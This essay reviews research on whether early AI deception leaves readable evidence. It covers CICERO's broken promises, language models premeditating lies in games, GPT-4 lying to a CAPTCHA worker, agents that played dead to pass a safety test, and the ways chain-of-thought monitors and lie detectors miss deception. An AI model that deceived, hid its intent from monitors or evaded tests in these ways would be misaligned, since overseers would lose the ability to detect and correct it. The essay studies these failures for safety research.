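1. A parser turns a message into a proposal, consisting of the orders the sender wants from the recipient and the orders the sender promises to give.
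2. CICERO's value function estimates how well each player would do if they followed the proposal or did something else.
3. A small neural network combines three differences between those estimates with a numerical representation of the message's wording, and predicts whether the message is a lie.

Suppose Austria asks Italy for support and promises not to attack Venice. Italy either accepts the proposal or follows its own plan, and Austria either keeps the promise or breaks it. The table shows invented values of *u*, the expected share of the final score for Italy (*I*) or Austria (*A*).

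| Name | Calculation | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | *u*ᴵ(accept, keep) − *u*ᴵ(own plan, keep) | 0.20 − 0.17 = 0.03 | What Italy gains by accepting an honest offer |
| Switch | *u*ᴵ(accept, keep) − *u*ᴵ(accept, break) | 0.20 − 0.11 = 0.09 | What Italy loses if it accepts and Austria breaks the promise |
| Edge | *u*ᴬ(accept, break) − *u*ᴬ(own plan, break) | 0.19 − 0.14 = 0.05 | What a dishonest Austria gains if Italy accepts |

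All three are positive here, so the offer is attractive, dangerous to accept and profitable to make dishonestly.

The training data came from twelve games between people who had marked each message they sent as true or false. Of 17,289 messages, 842 were lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the classifier on 344 messages in which experts had marked the proposals, plus another 1,500. They tested it on 1,000 others, of which 80 were lies, and compared it with a small version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and an earlier neural network for detecting lies in Diplomacy.

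| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Llama, asked whether the message is deceptive | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Llama, comparing the proposal with orders CICERO predicts | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Earlier neural network | 0.26 | 0.17 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of them lies, and missed the other 61 lies. Because it flagged so few messages, its true precision could plausibly be from about 0.76 to 0.99. Llama found more lies when asked directly, but only by flagging almost half of all messages.

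Wongkamjan and colleagues write that they aimed to maximise recall, so that players would stop and think about suspicious offers. But their detector, CTRL-D, is usually right when it flags a lie and misses three lies in four. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal for the parser to extract. People also lie by feigning loyalty or inventing excuses, and CTRL-D cannot calculate values for those lies. Correcting the parser's errors by hand in the other 20 raised recall only to 0.30.

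The one false alarm was a German offer to Russia, which Germany honored even though it could have gained by betraying Russia. Mistakes like this are hard to avoid because the three differences measure whether a player would gain by lying. They are the same for an honest player and a liar in the same position, so the classifier can distinguish the two only by wording. The main results don't include a version of the classifier that uses wording alone, so it is unclear how much CICERO's value function contributed.

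Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran CTRL-D on messages that humans and CICERO sent in Meta's collection of 40,000 games. It flagged 1.4 percent of them. Reviewers compared the flagged messages with the senders' final orders and judged 73 percent to be deceptive. Those would be about 1 percent of all messages, so if the senders lied in 5 percent of their messages, as people did in the annotated games, CTRL-D would have caught about a fifth of the lies. The reviewers could not distinguish a lie from a change of plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report a separate result for CICERO.

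Like the 2024 detector of broken commitments, CTRL-D would probably have missed the disputed CICERO cases that named no specific order. It may even have missed the promise to defend the North Sea, because it checks messages that ask the recipient for a specific order.

### Reading plans from a network's activations

A program that outputs only moves may still have computed a plan. Researchers can look for one in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes a position.

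Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the activations of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The network has no separate planning component. For each square of the board, they trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes trained on the board itself instead of the activations did much worse, which suggests that the network had worked out the routes.

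A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 with two routes for pushing a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They changed the activations so that the probe would read a plan to take the long route instead, and checked whether the agent took it.

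| Edit to the last layer | Agent walks the long route | Agent pushes the box along the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the probe | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Random, of similar size | 27.8% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network acts on the plan. It also means researchers can recover something like a logged plan from a program nobody designed to produce one.

The method has so far worked best over short distances and in games with nothing hidden. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which analyses another Sokoban network, describes a large level that the network fails because its plan fades after 10 to 15 squares. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarises similar work on the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which found representations of good future moves up to three turns ahead (counting both sides' turns), but calls these results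 task-specific. A decoded plan may also differ from the move the program makes. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a chess network's learned preferences can override the result of its look-ahead.

To find deception, researchers would also need to know what the network computes about hidden information. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) uses probes to look for estimates of players' hidden cards in a network trained on poker records. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) does the same for language models in several games, and finds a gap between what the models appear to believe and how they act. These probes look for a player's beliefs about hidden facts, but a bluff also depends on the opponent's beliefs about the player.

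Generals.io would be a good game in which to try this for feints. Researchers could retrain the agent with its published code in about a week, then train a probe to predict where its main army will attack 20 moves later. If the probe predicted an attack on the right flank while troops were approaching the left, the approach was probably not a real attack that the agent later abandoned. The troops might still be scouting, so researchers would also need to edit the agent's plan. If they changed the target of the main attack from right to left, a feint on the left should stop or move elsewhere, but scouting might continue there.

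### What language models write before breaking promises

General-purpose language models that play Diplomacy sometimes state their intent. In *AI Diplomacy*, which the media company Every launched in June 2025, 18 models played against each other, seven at a time. Firstpost reports, citing the project's creator Alex Duffy, that OpenAI's o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". (The article calls the model ChatGPT 3.0.) A developer could find an entry like that with a text search. It is one selected entry, though, and Every says Anthropic's Claude models often chose peace over victory.

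A later paper from the project, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, measured how often four models broke their promises. The averages ranged from 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 percent for Kimi K2. The models broke 66 to 76 percent of promises to support another player's units but only 10 to 30 percent of promises to stay neutral. These rates aren't comparable with CICERO's, which are shares of all messages. Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes, since the game software rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid in the project's benchmark games. The paper doesn't compare the diaries with the orders, so it can't show how many broken promises the models had planned in writing.

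In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in six simpler games. Five copies of a model played ten rounds together. In each round, every player wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then chose its real move. When a player broke its word, Shi and colleagues counted the break as premeditated if the player's plan had already differed from its announcement.

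In one game, the players share a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 ordered a different meal from the one it had announced 96.7 percent of the time, and in over 96 percent of those cases it had planned the mismatch privately. A typical plan would be to announce the cheap meal and order the expensive one. Llama 4 Maverick broke its word even more often, but not exploitatively, since it announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one.

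GPT-5.2's private plans were much less informative in a game where at least one player must volunteer to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. Only 4.5 percent of its broken announcements were premeditated. In 27.9 percent of all cases, it planned a move, announced the same move and then made the other one. Players saw all the announcements before choosing, so GPT-5.2 may have backed out of volunteering once it saw that someone else would do it. That would be a change of plan like the ones Meta's team described in CICERO, and searching the private plans would not have revealed it in advance.

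### Whether the notes can be trusted

The high agreement in the restaurant game is partly a result of the experiment's design. Shi and colleagues asked each model separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. They then included the model's private plan in the prompts for its announcement and its move. A model given the plan "announce cheap, choose expensive" just before choosing is likely to follow it, even if the plan was a poor record of the process that produced it.

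But if the model follows its notes, they are useful evidence about its next move. Researchers could test whether it does the way Bush and colleagues tested the Sokoban plans, by changing "expensive" to "cheap" in the private plan, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the choice changes. If it doesn't, the plan only describes a decision that the model made some other way.

An earlier study from the same group, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found much less openness. Nine models played one-round versions of the same games and broke their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios. GPT-5.1 then read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and rated it from 1, for reasoning that didn't mention the announcement, to 5, for reasoning in which the model considered, for example, whether anyone would notice. Most models usually broke their word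 without acknowledging it in their reasoning.

The models had different tasks in the two studies. In the earlier one, the researchers assigned the announcements, so the models had less reason to treat them as their own promises. The researchers also did not ask the models to plan to say one thing and do another. A model could work out that catching five fish gave the highest payoff and catch five, without mentioning that it had announced two. To find the deception, a developer would have to compare the reasoning with the announcement, just as they would have to compare CICERO's planned moves with its messages.

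When notes do admit deception, they can contain information missing from every record of the wordless programs. In one conversation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a buyer recognised in its private reasoning that a deal would benefit it, but told the seller the opposite. Facebook's 2017 bargaining agents left no comparable record when they asked for worthless books. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play national leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis and write out their assessments before acting. One wrote directly about its opponent's beliefs: "State Beta may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit".

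Payne also found that Claude Sonnet 4, in games without a deadline, almost always did what it had signalled while the stakes were low, then went beyond its signals as the conflict grew. His article for King's College London describes the early honesty as a deliberate way of building trust. The moves alone can't support that reading, because the Learned Deviator also kept its word until it gained by breaking it, and it wasn't trying to build trust. Claude's notes from the early turns could support it if Claude had written that it was being honest so that it could exploit the trust later.

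Someone still has to find those notes. Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, and researchers increasingly use another language model to read such text, though it also makes mistakes. A model's own report is also a weak standard for deciding whether it lied. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) criticizes a test based on the party game Werewolf for relying on such reports. In that test, language models playing the werewolves made deceptive statements on 31 percent of their turns, according to their own reports of whether they were honest, so any lie a model didn't report would not have been counted.

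## Whether these cases refute the expectation of readable early deception

The expectation that early AI deception will be detectable began as a claim that it would be clumsy, years before language models reasoned in text. Ben Goertzel, who develops the open-source AI system OpenCog, made this claim in reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win.

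In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel described a system that grows to human-level intelligence while people teach it their values in real situations. It has little computing power beyond what its teachers' requests demand. He thought it would very probably end up with those values, because having them is easier than faking them, and "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) accepted that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested looking for one in experiments on AIs below human level.

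Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, used the name "sordid stumble" for Goertzel's view that an AI with bad values shows them before it has learned which behaviour people object to and how to hide it. They also built the disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel into a risk model, which calculates the probability of catastrophe as the product of six factors. One factor is the chance that people fail to contain the AI, which is lower if they can spot its values early. If that chance were 0.8 under Bostrom's view and 0.4 under Goertzel's (invented figures), the final risk would be twice as high under Bostrom's view.

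### From clumsy lies to written plans

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try but, unlike Yudkowsky, thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it. In particular, he thinks researchers can study in advance how an AI might change its outward behaviour to deceive its programmers. He also doubts that AI systems will hide their abilities while they wait for a chance to cause trouble, because training selects against systems that don't do impressive things.

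Christiano expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so what people learn from early failures may not force companies to solve it. His argument does not depend on deceptive systems writing down their plans. The game programs, if anything, support him, because they gave researchers small, inexpensive examples of deceptive behaviour to study.

Plans became readable when models began to reason at length in text before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues that developers can monitor this text, the chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It reports that misbehaving models often write things like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage".

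Korbak and colleagues base part of their argument on how the models work. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, networks that pass information through a fixed stack of layers for each word or part of a word they produce. Information from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down and then reads it, so a long enough chain of consecutive steps must pass through the text. The researchers conclude that on hard enough tasks a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can normally understand what it writes there.

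On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning, but it doesn't need to, so monitoring is less dependable. Even on hard tasks, the written reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the network's activations. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms will require difficult reasoning.

GPT-4 gave a well-known early example of readable intent. In a test described by Fortune (2026), it tried to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. It wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot," which is a very plain statement of intent, but it did so because the researchers had prompted it for its reasoning.

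### The argument in three steps

Anyone who relies on written intent to reveal every early case of deception needs something like this argument:

1. To deceive strategically, a system must reason explicitly about how to mislead someone.
2. In early systems, that reasoning appears in words people can read.
3. Developers, or monitoring programs working for them, read those words and notice the deception while it is still small.

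Goertzel's and Christiano's arguments don't need these steps, and Korbak and colleagues defend a weaker version of the second step, limited to hard tasks. The strong form of the argument is still worth stating because people could easily generalize from examples like the CAPTCHA lie. According to the Fortune article, GPT-4 had to model what another person was thinking to tell that lie, which might lead someone to conclude that every deceiver has to do the same.

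The game programs refute the expectation that early deception will be readable. DeepMind's Conditional Deviator meets the functional definition of deception, although it only compares the average values of keeping and breaking a promise.

The Deviator's designers wrote its rule for breaking promises, so it can't show that training alone produces deception. The poker programs are better evidence of that, since nobody programmed their bluffs, but it is disputed whether an equilibrium bluff deceives anyone. Still, the Deviator is enough to refute the claim that deception requires reasoning about beliefs, and the poker programs show that self-play can produce misleading actions without such reasoning.

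Counting CICERO's planning or Ataraxos's search as reasoning would preserve the claim that deception requires explicit reasoning, but not the claim that this reasoning appears in words, because both programs work with moves and numbers. And DeepNash, which barely searches, does little that anyone would call reasoning when it chooses a move.

### What is left for language models

These cases are not evidence about how often language models write down their plans to deceive. Pluribus would have bluffed without writing anything down whether language models wrote out 99 percent of such plans or 1 percent, so the fact that it did should not change anyone's estimate. The same is true of CICERO. It contained a language model, but Meta gave that model no place to write down reasons.

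These cases therefore do not refute the claim that general-purpose language models typically state their intent. That claim has to be judged on evidence from language models, which is mixed. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2's private plans revealed nearly all of its broken announcements in one game but very few in another. Korbak and colleagues themselves acknowledge that monitoring the chain of thought misses some misbehaviour.

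The game programs do help identify where the claim is likely to fail. DeepNash can disguise a Scout in a single pass through its network because training on some 5.5 billion games left it little to work out during play. Korbak and colleagues' argument about working memory applies to reasoning that is too long for a single pass. A language model that has to invent an excuse for a suspicious stranger may well need to think it through in text, but if its training had rewarded the same misleading answer many thousands of times, it might give that answer without reasoning in text first.

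Future models may also become more like the game programs. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could switch to architectures that reason in strings of numbers and "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". More reinforcement learning could make the text drift from ordinary English, and training a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning could make that reasoning a worse guide to its decisions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile for similar reasons, and proposes ways that take little effort for developers to track how legible a model's reasoning remains.

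### Deception with no moment of decision

Park and colleagues, who did more than anyone to publicise the game cases, use them to argue that AI systems have learned to deceive, but don't ask whether early deception will be readable. The most direct argument against the sordid stumble is in a forum post that Stuart Armstrong co-wrote, which uses a newsfeed as its example, not a game.

In the example, a company promises to show people only unbiased stories. Readers label each story as biased or unbiased, and the company trains a program to collect as many "unbiased" labels as possible. So the program is learning to make stories look unbiased to readers who have biases. If its reward covers a whole month, it can also gain by changing the readers. For example, it might learn that one blatantly slanted story makes the twenty around it seem fair.

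Suppose readers normally label 60 percent of stories unbiased. Twenty-one ordinary stories would then get 12.6 such labels on average. If replacing one of them with a blatantly biased story raised the rate for the other twenty to 80 percent, those twenty would get 16. With billions of readers, the program could find this trick by accident, repeat it with similar people and gradually learn which slanted story works on whom, without ever forming a thought about starting to lie.

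This is only a thought experiment, but the same process probably taught Facebook's bargaining agents to say "Deal" before making a counter-offer. In both cases, a program repeats whatever gets a good response, and that response happens to depend on a false impression.

One good reply, from a commenter on the post, is that developers could put the newsfeed program in a test world with simulated readers whose manipulation they can measure. The program would either manipulate those readers and be caught, or hold back because it was being tested, which would be a treacherous turn after all. The Learned Deviator, for example, would fail such a test. Simple wordless deceivers may therefore be hard to read but fairly easy to provoke into deceiving, provided developers know what sort of deception to test for.

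The forum overview *Treacherous Turn* lists "how common is deception?" among the questions whose answers decide between Bostrom's view and Goertzel's. The game programs help answer that question only if they resemble other AI systems, and there are several reasons to think they don't.

### Games reward deception

All of these programs play games in which misleading another player can help them win and the rules permit it. A poker program that never bluffed would play badly. Such cases are a poor basis for estimating how often an AI system will deceive people when it is writing software or answering medical questions.

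The incentive to deceive explains why a program deceives, but not whether it leaves a written plan. To defend the claim about readable plans, the objection needs a further argument. Perhaps deception needs no deliberation where it is normal, but a system trained to be honest would have to reason its way past that training, and that reasoning would be visible in what it writes.

CICERO is the only one of these programs that bears on the expectation that early deception will be readable, because it is the only one that its developer, Meta, tried to make honest. It still made false statements, without any written deliberation. However, it had no commitment to honesty that it would have needed to reason its way past.

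That answers the objection only in part. Meta's measures acted on CICERO's messages, but the game's scoring still rewarded a well-timed attack on an ally, and nothing in CICERO's training penalised a broken promise as such. The case therefore shows that designers can aim for honesty and still get silent betrayals when the incentive to betray remains. How a system would behave if its training had consistently punished deception is still unknown from this case.

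### The people deceived were opponents

None of these programs, from Libratus to CICERO, misled its developers. Libratus's developers, for example, could look at its cards whenever they liked. The worry is about developers who fail to notice deception, so these cases leave a gap in the evidence.

A program that doesn't reason in words would leave no written plan whether it deceived an opponent or its developers. Deceiving developers may require more thought, though, because the system would have to work out what they can see, when they are testing it and what would make them suspicious. Korbak and colleagues expect sabotage and similar plans to need extended reasoning because they involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. If that is right, a language model would be more likely to leave written evidence when it deceives its developers than when it bluffs at cards.

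One counterexample comes from outside game-playing. Park and colleagues describe AI agents that "learned to play dead" to get past a safety test designed to remove the fastest-replicating variants. The agents need not have understood the test. If some happened to stay still during it, they survived and multiplied while the others disappeared. A test that removes the agents it catches favours those it misses, so it can produce behaviour that fools the tester even if no human or machine planned it.

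It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The process requires applying the same test to many variants, or in many rounds of training. A developer who tests a finished model once and leaves it unchanged does not create that pressure.

### Designers could have seen it coming

Theory predicts bluffing in poker, so the makers of Libratus and Pluribus did not need a written plan to discover it. Anyone who has watched people play Stratego would expect DeepNash and Ataraxos to bluff too. DeepMind's team wrote the Deviators' rules, and an economist could predict roughly when a StarCraft or Generals.io program should feint. The objection applies less well to the bargaining agents, since Lewis and colleagues described feigned interest as something the agents had learned without human design.

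The objection is right that developers can anticipate deception in the programs it covers without reading a plan. In the one-chip poker game, a few lines of algebra show how often a player should bluff before any program has played a hand, because the payoffs are simple and written down. Developers of a general-purpose model don't have a list of every situation in which training happened to reward creating a false impression. Where they can't work out the incentives, they depend more on reading the model's plan, and the game programs show that there may be no readable plan.

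Developers can also expect deception and still fail to catch it. Meta's team knew that a Diplomacy program trained on human messages would sometimes lie, so they built a filter for lies about its moves, but the filter missed about a third of them in a test. The team would have found it hard to predict that the program would claim to be on the phone with a girlfriend.

### Narrow experts and weak generalists

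Pluribus, DeepNash, Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent played better than most or all of their human opponents, and AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level. Goertzel was talking about systems still learning to cope with people in general. A program that has mastered one game is little evidence of how well a beginner would lie, so these cases do little to refute the claim that early deception will be clumsy.

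This point gives much less support to the claim about readable plans, because bad bluffs leave no more of a written plan than good ones. In the small poker game, the training algorithm was betting every losing hand by the eighth round. A developer would find no more explanation for that poor play than for the balanced bluffing that came later. Facebook's bargaining agents were not experts either, and often failed to reach a deal with people. They too left no written plan when they asked for things they didn't want.

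The Learned Deviator also casts some doubt on Goertzel's reason for expecting clumsiness. It behaves like an honest agent until the conditions for breaking a contract are met, so it has no web of lies to maintain. Its only extra work, compared with the honest version, is to check two numbers each turn. This comparison is close to the experiment Goertzel had proposed.

Goertzel could fairly answer that keeping contracts is much simpler than having human values, and that DeepMind built the honest procedure into the agent. A weak general system would have to learn both how to behave well and when to stop behaving well. It would also lack billions of practice games for each new situation, so it would have to work out many of its deceptions on the spot, which a language model would probably do in text. This difference between narrow and general systems is a reason to expect more readable plans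 from early language models, as long as they are improvising.

### Readers found CICERO's betrayals

People discovered the disputed CICERO cases by reading its published conversations, and Lewis and colleagues found their agents' feigned interest the same way, so words did expose the deception in these programs. The objection doesn't extend to the poker, Stratego and strategy-game programs, because they wrote nothing.

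Readers found CICERO's deception by comparing its messages to England with its messages to Germany. They still can't tell from the transcript whether CICERO meant its promise about the North Sea when it sent it. A written statement of intent could have done much to settle that. The case supports the more modest expectation that systems which deceive people in conversation will leave detectable contradictions.

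In one message, CICERO came close to stating an intent, telling Germany that England believed it had French support. Players who attack together have to coordinate, and in Diplomacy they do so in writing. An AI system that needs accomplices may therefore leave readable evidence even if it plans without words, provided that developers can see the messages and that the messages reflect the plan. It is doubtful that CICERO's messages reflected its plans.

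Someone also had to read the evidence, and the North Sea promise took nine months to come to light. Baum and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that an AI with no skill at deception can still deceive people who aren't trying hard to notice. An automated monitor of the kind Korbak and colleagues recommend could have read all 40 games within hours. It might have flagged the contradictory promises, but it would have had no chain of thought to check them against.
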